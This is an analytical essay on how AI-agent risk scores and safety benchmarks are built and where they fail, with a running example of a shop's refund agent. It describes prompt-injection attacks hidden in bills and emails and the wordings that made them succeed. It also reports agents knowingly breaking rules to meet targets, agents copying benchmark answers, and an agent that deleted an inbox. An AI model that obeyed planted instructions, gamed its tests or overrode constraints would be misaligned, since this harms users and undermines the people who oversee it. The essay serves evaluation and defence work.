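*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a Degree of Autonomy score for banks to use. Banks already keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by importance. The score has three inputs, although its name suggests only one.

Impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 10 and reflects the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Tool complexity, *T*, depends on the number of tools and what each can do. A read-only internal tool counts 0.5, a read-only external tool 1, a tool that makes reversible changes 2.5, and a tool that makes irreversible changes 5. The total cannot exceed 20:

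T = the smaller of 20 and the sum of (weight × number of tools) over the four classes

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more (75% of the maximum) are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 (40%) but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest risk, the reverse of ARC's numbering.

| Input | Refund agent | Value |
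|---|---|---|
| Impact | Small payments and possible leaks of addresses | I = 4 |
| Autonomy | Escalates exceptions; most routine actions go unreviewed | A = 4 |
| Order search | Read-only, internal | 0.5 |
| Email | Irreversible | 5 |
| Refunds | Irreversible, by analogy with wire transfers | 5 |

So T = 10.5, and

R = 0.6 × (4 × 4) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 9.6 + 4.2 = 13.8.

The refund agent is in the lowest-risk tier here and in the highest under ARC. Part of the difference comes from the impact scale, on which a 10 means direct write access to something like a trading system. The tier also depends on a close call between an impact score of 4 and 5. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a 5 to an agent whose recommendations go to a person with consequential authority. The refund agent acts without such a person, but only with small sums, so either score is defensible. A 5 would bring its total to 16.2 and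 move it up to Tier 2.

The cap on *T* prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an indexing agent with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the tool weights to impact times autonomy would give it 32 points, but their formula gives it 9.2. They claim to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier, but their argument shows only that the tool term, which contributes at most 8 points, cannot reach the 15.2 cut-off by itself. However, if the shop gave its agent eight more read-only lookups, *T* would rise to 14.5 and the score to 15.4, enough for Tier 2.

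### AIVSS: scoring a vulnerability

OWASP's AIVSS is meant to help the shop's engineers identify an agent's most urgent flaw, which they can't do from a score for the whole agent. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

AIVSS starts from a flaw's score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS takes account of how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, remember and use tools. It therefore adds a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

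uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

*F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The ratings cover autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor. OWASP uses the severity bands from CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

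In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives people inaccurate answers. The attack takes skill and does limited damage, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP rates the assistant 1 for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the other three factors. That gives *F* = 6.5, and

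uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1 after rounding.

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High, mostly because of the agent around it. In such cases, OWASP recommends prioritizing restrictions on the agent over patching the flaw. For example, without long-term memory, the assistant's *F* would fall to 5.5 and the score to 6.3, which is Medium. The refund agent's notes on earlier complaints are a similar kind of memory.

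The High result also depends on one doubtful rating. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But under OWASP's rubric, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or can write or run code, while agents that can change only their own prompts or settings get 0.5. With a rating of 0.5, the final score would be 6.7, again Medium.

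The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score and is 0.67 for "strong" mitigation. No flaw with strong mitigation can therefore score above 6.7, so none can be rated High or Critical. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker infects a company's internal systems through an agent. Strong mitigation would lower that flaw's score from 9.9 to 6.6, which is below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

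### Eticas: from a leak rate to a grade

Eticas grades a system on its test results, following steps set out by Galdon Clavell and colleagues. An auditor runs a probe, a procedure that tries to trigger a failure under set conditions, and calculates a metric from the results, such as the share of attempts that leaked data. Severity bands convert the metric into a severity from 0 to 5, and the highest severity across a risk's probes determines that risk's grade, from A to E. To grade a category, such as privacy, Eticas starts from the worst grade within it and adjusts for how many of the category's risks give cause for concern.

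The paper illustrates the method with a test in which someone enters an email address into a model's context and the tester counts how often the model later reveals it. The figures come from the DecodingTrust benchmark's published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023. They show how the grading works but are not evidence about current models.

| Probe | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
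| The prompt contains no example of a leak | 0% | 1 |
| The prompt contains one example | 51% | 4 |
| The prompt contains three examples | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. Eticas also records whether a problem is isolated, focal or systemic. This problem is systemic because two of the three probes reached severity 3 or more.

The mean of the three rates is 45%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that such an average would hide the most useful finding, that the model refuses a plain request but complies after light prompting.

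The bands also depend on how the leak happens. Severity 5 starts at a 60% disclosure rate for data that a user entered into the conversation, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because the user doesn't know that the memorised data is exposed. A rate of 51% would therefore be severity 4 for the first kind of leak and severity 5 for the second. The distinction is reasonable, but the thresholds are still judgements, and the paper calls them a first-pass calibration. It adds that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate.

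Eticas publishes its thresholds only for this worked example, so the shop could not use them to convert its 7% attack success rate into a grade.

### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

An ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, has levels with an order but no known distances between them. An assessor can label these levels 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 5 would express the same order. Multiplying or averaging the labels is therefore a problem, because the result depends on which numbers the assessor chose.

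Suppose the shop rates two other agents on impact and autonomy, and multiplies the ratings to decide which to test first.

| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Product with labels 1, 2, 3 | Product with labels 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-ordering agent | Medium | Medium | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Newsletter agent | Low | High | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The stock-ordering agent ranks first with the usual labels but second to the newsletter agent with the other labels, even though nobody has learned anything new about either agent or changed their judgement of it. Averages have the same weakness. The two agents tie at 2 with the usual labels, but the newsletter agent leads by 3 to 2 with the others.

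The Degree of Autonomy score uses this kind of multiplication. An agent at autonomy level 4, where people see only the exceptions, gets twice the product of an equally consequential agent at level 2, where a person has time to stop each action. Narayanan and Nagaraj offer no evidence for that ratio.

When an agent fails its tests, the same paper adds 15 points to the score of every agent that depends on it, directly or through others, and 5 points for each blocked agent in between. It does not use the resulting totals to choose which agents to shut off, because three blocked agents would add as many points as one failed agent, and the penalties are only calibration choices. Instead, it blocks every agent that depends on a failed one. The same reasoning would count against using a weighted total to assign tiers.

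OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 on its scale does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat scores within one band as equal. But these warnings cover only the final score, and OWASP has already added up ten ordinal ratings to produce it. Counting "partial" as 0.5 is a convention. At 0.6, OWASP's example of a poisoned memory would score 9.0 instead of 8.9 and be rated Critical instead of High.

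Multiplication is sound when the inputs are real quantities. If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a month and wrongly refunds 2% of them at an average of $60, the shop loses $1,200 a month, which is twice as bad as losing $600. The same calculation is harder for leaked addresses, because the shop would first have to put a price on a leak.

### Peak, mean and weighted sum

The method of combining ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose an assessor rates two agents on ARC's twelve dimensions. A records assistant reads regulated medical files but is otherwise harmless, so it gets one 3 and eleven 1s. An office assistant gets a 2 on every dimension.

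| Rule | Where it appears | Records assistant | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | ARC's tiers; Eticas's grade for a single risk | **3** | 2 |
| Mean | ARC's average, which does not affect the tier | 1.17 | **2.00** |
| Sum, equal weights | AIVSS's ten factors | 14 | **24** |
| Sum, data sensitivity × 12 | Invented, to show the effect of weights | **47** | 46 |

A mean can hide one serious rating among many low ones. A weighted sum can too, depending on the weights. In this example, the records assistant ranks higher only if data sensitivity counts more than eleven times as much as any other dimension. Few people would choose a weight that high, even if they believed that access to medical files should decide the ranking.

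The peak has the advantage of using only the order of the levels. If every dimension uses the same labels, renumbering the levels without changing their order cannot reverse the ranking of two agents. The peak still requires a 3 on one dimension to be about as serious as a 3 on another, which is doubtful in ARC, where keeping long-term notes counts as much as taking irreversible actions. It also ignores breadth, so an agent with one 3 ranks the same as an agent with twelve 3s. Eticas's label, which distinguishes isolated from systemic problems, restores some of that information.

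When the ratings come from tests, the peak also tends to rise with the number of tests. Suppose the refund agent obeys 10% of hidden instructions, whatever their style, and an auditor tries ten styles with 20 emails each. The chance that at least one style will show a success rate of 25% or more is about 36%, compared with about 4% if the auditor tries only one style. The more thorough auditor may therefore give the same agent a worse grade. Extra probes can find real weaknesses, but some of the difference is noise.

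### What evidence supports the scores

A study could test whether a risk score works by checking whether assessors who score the same agent separately reach the same result, and whether agents with high scores go on to cause more harm than agents with low ones.

Liu and colleagues report neither for ARC. They call their example ratings illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on 17 simulated agents. The simulation shows that their procedure works as specified, but it cannot show that the score predicts harm, because they invented the agents' impact and autonomy ratings. OWASP wrote its example scenarios to demonstrate its formula, which it has yet to calibrate against real deployments. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran Eticas's method from probe to grade on a public benchmark. This is better evidence than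 a hypothetical example, but it shows only that auditors can carry out the steps, not that a system graded E leaks more data in use than one graded C.

Testing agreement between raters would take fairly little work. Two assessors could each score fifty agents, and a researcher could calculate Cohen's kappa from the results. Kappa's correction for chance would be important for ARC. If both assessors put 90% of agents in Tier 3 and the rest in Tier 2, they would agree on 82% of agents even if they assigned the tiers at random (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Assessors could also agree on an agent's tier while disagreeing a lot about the agent. The refund agent's lenient and strict totals, for example, are eight points apart but fall in the same tier.

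Comparing scores with incidents would take longer and require counts of exposed agents or tasks, which the lists of risks lack. High-tier agents might also have fewer incidents because they received stricter controls, so a researcher would have to account for those controls.

### The case for coarse scores

These scores are most defensible as a way to decide which agents to test first. A company with two hundred agents cannot test them all thoroughly at once, and it does not need precise measurements to see that it should test an agent that trades shares before one that formats reports. Liu and colleagues suggest using ARC when a company buys or deploys an agent, and again when the agent gets new tools or data. OWASP tells users to rely on severity bands rather than decimal scores. It is also developing decision trees that lead a team through questions about its own situation to an action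 instead of a number.

This defence is a good reply to much of the criticism about arithmetic. If a rough order is enough, an error of a few points does little damage, and a false alarm takes up some of an assessor's time.

However, triage works only if the scores separate urgent cases from the rest. Liu and colleagues place four of their seven example types in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. They rate even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept as medium risk. The CVSS scores for OWASP's ten examples cover all four bands from Low to Critical, but seven of the AIVSS scores are Critical and three are High. A team that treats scores within a band as equal, as OWASP advises, would give seven of the ten flaws the same top priority. OWASP chose its examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores in ordinary use may be more spread out.

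Triage can also give a risky agent too low a score. Narayanan and Nagaraj require prompt-injection tests for Tier 1 agents, but only a check on the distribution of outputs for Tier 3. With an impact rating of 4, the refund agent is in Tier 3, so the shop could follow the procedure correctly and never test its agent with an email containing hidden instructions. A cautious shop would calculate the score with impact ratings of both 4 and 5, see that the tier changes, and run the injection test.

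## What behavioural tests of agents measure

Researchers publish behavioural tests as benchmarks, which score every agent on the same tasks in the same way. Most scores are percentages, but two agents can earn the same percentage for very different reasons.

### One test, from task to verdict

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated workplaces: an office suite, a workplace chat, a travel agency and an online bank. A test at the bank has five steps.

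1. The tester loads the bank with invented accounts, transactions and files, and gives the agent 11 tools that read or change them.
2. The tester pairs a user's task, such as paying December's bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
3. The tester hides the attacker's instruction in the text of the bill.
4. The agent receives the user's request, opens the bill and calls whichever tools it chooses.
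5. Two short programs inspect the bank's records. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether the attacker got the money.

Each run therefore gets two yes-or-no answers, one for whether the agent completed the user's task and one for whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Both can be yes, as when an agent pays the user's bill and also steals from the user. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attackers' goals, or 144 pairs. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 pairs across the four workplaces, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900.

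To test the refund agent this way, the shop would need a copy of its inbox and order database, and a payment log that records refunds without moving real money. The user's task would be to settle the complaint about the cracked kettle, and the attacker's goal would be to get the $190 refund.

### Attack success rate

AgentDojo's main security metric is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted / all cases attempted

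The rate depends on both the agent and the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues' most effective wording presented the attack as an important message from the user. It worked on GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names, but a similar version with the wrong name for the user worked in only 23.2%. Picking the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by another 10%. These figures are out of date, but wording still affects the result, so if the shop's agent resists 93 of 100 poisoned emails, the reason may be that the emails were badly written.

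An average can also hide the cases that matter most to a particular user. In one defence, the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text and cannot use the others afterwards. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, but the defence cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. The refund agent has this problem because it needs the refund tool to settle honest complaints.

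A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. AgentDojo partly controls for this by giving agents the attacker's task as an ordinary request, which shows whether they can do it. The rate also excludes partial successes. One attack asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Its success rate was 0%, although GPT-4o often did one of the two.

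InjecAgent, the other well-known injection test from 2024, uses the same metric in a simpler setting. The tester gives the model a single tool result that already contains the attack, so the model does not have to take the steps that would lead to it. The test measures how the model responds to an injected instruction, but not how often an agent would encounter one in actual use.

In both tests, the agent should ignore the planted instruction. But some instructions in a customer's email are legitimate, such as a request to send the replacement to a new address. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would do well against attacks but badly at customer service. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safety filter, includes both helpful and hostile instructions from third parties.

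### Harmful requests and tempting targets

AgentHarm tests what happens when the user is the wrongdoer. It gives agents malicious tasks with several steps, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An equivalent for the shop would be an employee who asks the agent to refund invented orders to his own card. AgentHarm has two main metrics:

refusal rate = tasks that the agent refuses / all harmful tasks

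harm score = average share of each harmful task that the agent completes, from 0 to 1

The refusal rate and harm score need not add up to 1. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 tasks and gets halfway through each of the other 60, its refusal rate is 40% and its harm score is 0.30. A clumsy agent can thus have a low harm score without refusing anything, and it may become more dangerous when its developer improves it. Li and colleagues cite early AgentHarm results, also from 2024, in which GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when testers made no attempt to defeat its safety training, and 73% when they added a standard text designed to do so.

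ODCV-Bench needs neither an attacker nor a malicious user. It gives an agent a performance target that the agent can reach more easily by breaking a rule. Told to keep customer satisfaction above 95%, for example, the refund agent might skip the delivery record and pay everyone. The metric is a misalignment rate:

misalignment rate = scenarios in which the agent breaks a constraint to reach its target / all scenarios

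Li and colleagues report that some leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead anyway. The violation rate alone does not separate such cases from ordinary mistakes. A tester could partly separate them by running each scenario again without the target. If the agent skips the delivery record in 30% of runs with the target and in 10% without it, the pressure to meet the target probably accounts for about 20 percentage points. This difference would still depend on how strongly the instructions stressed the target.

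### An agent that refuses everything

None of these safety metrics rewards an agent for doing its job. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, a harm score of 0 and a misalignment rate of 0%. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work on business websites, avoids this by giving credit only for tasks that the agent finishes without breaking any of the stated policies:

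completion under policy = tasks completed with no policy violation / all tasks

Suppose the shop tests three agents on 100 valid complaints, each with a hidden instruction to pay extra. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Complaints settled | Settled under policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 7% | 88% | 83% |
| Eager | 30% | 96% | 68% |

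The cautious agent obeyed seven hidden instructions. In five of those cases it also settled the complaint, so only 83 of its 88 settled complaints count as completed under policy. The eager agent obeyed a hidden instruction and settled the complaint in 28 cases. The attack success rate ranks the useless agent first, and the plain completion rate ranks the eager agent first. A sensible shop would choose the cautious agent, which only completion under policy ranks first.

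AgentDojo has a similar metric, utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. It also reports how many tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Many other benchmarks lack such a check; Li and colleagues describe the field as "often safety-only".

Completion under policy treats every violation alike, so an email without the required greeting lowers the score as much as a leaked address. It also covers only written policies. The score depends on the mix of tasks too. When a customer asks for a refund that she is not owed, the correct outcome is no payment, and a check of the payment log alone will pass an agent that did nothing. If half the test complaints were of this kind, an agent that refused every request would score 50%.

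### Succeeding more than once

Most benchmarks run each task once, which cannot show whether an agent fails on the same cases every time. Suppose two refund agents each settle 90% of complaints correctly. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every complaint, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it settles the same complaint correctly eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Agent B always succeeds on 90% of complaints, so it gets eight successes in a row on each of those. It always fails on the rest, which come from customers with two open orders. Over 1,000 complaints, the two agents each make about 100 mistakes. The shop can prevent B's mistakes by sending customers with two open orders to a person, but no such rule would prevent A's.

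An agent's pass^k is the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all *k* runs. Its pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which for Agent A is almost 100% when *k* is eight. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can keep the best of eight drafts, but the shop cannot issue eight refunds and keep only the best one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study based on repeated runs. It assessed consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and the study used 26 of its airline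 tasks.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats, and asked the agent how confident it was after each task. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

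| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − (edits that turn one run's sequence into another's / length of the longer one) | 0.58–0.78 |
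| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio after paraphrasing | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
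| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity among tasks with a violation | 0.39–0.88 |

Agent B scores the maximum of 1 for outcome consistency because its success rate on each complaint is either 0 or 1. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. By design, the metric does not reflect whether the agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that completed 66.5% scored 0.69.

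The table uses a corrected formula. In their preprint, the researchers divided an estimate of variance that was too large for pass-or-fail data by the largest variance possible at that success rate. Any task with mixed results then scored below zero, which they rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore looked as inconsistent as one that succeeded three times out of five, whereas the corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. Lassiter and Bent's survey reprints the old formula. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language summary in *New Paper* gave a range of 30–75%, which also predates the correction, so the rise from those figures to the current 0.55–0.87 does not show progress.

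Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they took. For example, the refund agent might read the email, find the order, check the delivery record, pay and reply in one run, but pay before checking the record in another. The types of action are identical, but turning one sequence of five into the other takes two edits, so the similarity in order is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Order matters a great deal in this case but may not in creative work, and Rabanser and colleagues let users leave this metric out.

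### Rephrased requests and stated confidence

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Some had more trouble with rephrased requests, even though these kept the original meaning and only imitated casual typing, with the abbreviations, fragments and small errors a shop should expect from its customers. Performance dropped more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer-service agent has fewer ways to go wrong after misreading a request. Because the metric is a ratio, a weak agent that does equally badly with both wordings gets a perfect score.

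Predictability, which depends on calibration and discrimination, would help the shop decide which complaints to pass to its supervisor. A well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. An agent that discriminates well is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every complaint and was right on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the supervisor choose which complaints to check.

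Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved unevenly. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of the tested agents, the supervisor would therefore catch about as many errors by checking complaints at random as by checking the ones where the agent was least confident.

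The overall predictability score can hide this weakness because it consists of the Brier score alone. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80.0% of tasks and had a Brier score of 0.81. If it had reported 80% confidence on every task, it would have scored 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. An agent can therefore score fairly high even if its confidence ratings contain no information about individual tasks.

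### What "compliance" and "harm" mean in the risk formula

Rabanser and colleagues write their risk formula, the frequency of violations times their average severity, as

risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm).

Both scores measure safety. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, and "harm" is 1 minus the average severity, so a harm score of 1 is the best possible result. This is why a higher harm score means lower risk in the second bracket.

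The harm score is higher when violations are less severe, so reading "harm" in its ordinary sense gives the wrong risk in the worst cases. Suppose an agent commits a violation of the highest severity in 2% of tasks. Its compliance is 0.98 and its harm score is 0, so its risk is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If the harm score were misread as the severity, which is 1, the risk would be 0.02 × 0 = 0, the same as for a perfect record. The mistake is easy to make because Princeton University's *Methodology* page describes the harm score as "the mean severity" just above a formula that subtracts the mean severity from 1. In AgentHarm, a high harm score is bad, which adds to the confusion.

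The severity weights also depend on how the researchers converted ratings into weights. They had GPT-4o rate each error from 0 to 10, and their instructions described exposure of personal data as "high" severity, with a rating of 6 to 8. But the conversion counted ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5, so a leaked address would typically count half as much as a deleted database.

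On τ-bench, the most common violations were financial errors, such as refunds of the wrong amount. The newest models made far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. They did not test attacks, so a safety score of 0.99 is no evidence that an agent would resist the kettle email.

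### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has risen steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were usually better calibrated and more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

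Part of the contrast comes from the scales. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the rise in reliability covers 58% of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, compared with 76% for accuracy. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than in the raw numbers.

Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar doubt in their plain-language summary. They do not expect agents to be fully reliable within three years, as a straight-line continuation of their measured trend would imply, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also respond to the objection that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They say high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on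 track to reach it.

That answer is convincing for a power station but less so for refunds. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 complaints a month would produce ten errors of at most $200 each, which the shop could probably afford even if they were unpredictable. Leaked addresses would be harder for the shop to accept.

The researchers acknowledge limits to this evidence. They used two benchmarks with only one software setup for each, and a different setup might change the results. They also turned off deliberate randomness in models that allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

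### Rules, people and models as judges

Every metric discussed so far requires somebody or something to decide what the agent did. AgentDojo uses rules, written as programs that inspect the records. The same records always produce the same verdict, and hidden text cannot change how the rules are applied. Debenedetti and colleagues chose rules because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

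A scoring rule can still be wrong, and the error then affects every run. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every agent's accuracy was higher on this corrected set. Calibration improved too, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

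Scoring rules can also reward cheating. GAIA's checker only compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, so it cannot detect whether the agent copied the answer. The Princeton team found that agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and it blocked these routes before publishing its final results.

People can catch such problems by reading what the agent did. On Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, manual scoring corrected a few grading errors in CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research. After those corrections and a change of software setup, Claude Opus 4.5 scored so well that the team declared the benchmark solved. However, the study of 15 agents produced far too many runs for people to check them all.

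Language models can read logs at that scale and judge things that are hard to put into rules. For example, an agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller knew the booking number. A rule that inspects only the final state of the database would pass the agent, but a language model that reads the whole conversation can flag the missing check.

The weakness of such a judge is its own error rate, which matters most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent commits violations in 2% of tasks, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of clean tasks. The judge will report violations in

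0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

of tasks, and three-quarters of its flags will be false. The best agents in the reliability study have compliance scores of 0.97 to 0.99, so a judge with even a small error rate could change their order. Rabanser and colleagues list this reliance on a language model as a limitation and plan safety metrics that people have validated. For the refund agent, a sensible division of labour would be to let rules check payments, have a language model screen the emails, and ask a person to review the flagged ones along with a random sample of the rest.

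### Time horizons measure capability

A well-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon, says nothing directly about safety. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours completes 80% of tasks that take a person four hours. The horizon refers to human working time, so it doesn't mean that the model can run unsupervised for 16 hours.

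The only information a time horizon uses about the agent's behaviour is whether it completed each task. A person can settle a refund complaint in a few minutes, so a long horizon suggests that the model is capable of the job, but it does not show whether the model would obey a hidden instruction or skip the delivery record to meet a target. More capable models can also be either more or less safe. In AgentDojo's 2024 results, the more capable models were easier to hijack, while in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest and most capable models broke the fewest rules.

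METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A buyer comparing two agents with horizons of 20 and 30 hours therefore could not conclude from those numbers that the second is more capable.

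## Whether different tests rank agents alike

Safety tests that cover different risks may favour different agents without contradicting each other. If a shop compares two refund agents, one may be better at ignoring hidden instructions in emails, and the other at refusing an employee who wants refunds on invented orders. It is more worrying if two tests of hidden instructions disagree, because the shop then cannot tell which agent resists such instructions better.

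Li and colleagues compared the designs of 40 safety benchmarks for agents, then ran twelve models on four of them. They concluded that the four rankings agreed no better than chance. Their survey of designs is useful, but the ranking result is doubtful because the scores for one of the four tests are probably reversed.

### How 40 benchmarks differ

Li and colleagues describe each benchmark by six design choices, which they call axes.

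| Design choice | Number of benchmarks, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source of the pressure to misbehave | Material the agent reads 13; other agents 9; incentives in the task 8; the agent's own tendencies 6; the user 4 |
| Realism of the environment | Sandbox 34; real tools in a sealed container 4; live websites 1; tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent can do | Use a fixed set of tools 26; use open-ended tools, such as running code 7; plan with a memory 6; only write text 1 |
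| Method of scoring | Rules 28; language model as judge 7; a mixture 4; human-written marking schemes 1 |
| What counts as a failure | One forbidden action 16; a pattern across scenarios 11; a harmful outcome 10; an underlying disposition 3 |
| Treatment of usefulness | Not measured 24; reported separately 12; combined with safety in one score 3; wrongful refusals counted 1 |

Most of these benchmarks test agents with limited tools in artificial settings, and 24 cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. Only two, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight failures by severity.

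No benchmark in the survey focuses mainly on robustness, although seven touch on it. Li and colleagues use the term for safe behaviour that continues when someone rewords a request or an early mistake carries over into later steps. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study measures the effect of rewording, but on benchmarks that other researchers built for other purposes.

The survey also found no test of what happens when an agent shortens its own history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so many agents summarise older material, and a summary can drop a safety instruction. Li and colleagues cite a user who told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. The refund agent could lose its rule about checking the delivery record in the same way, even without an attacker.

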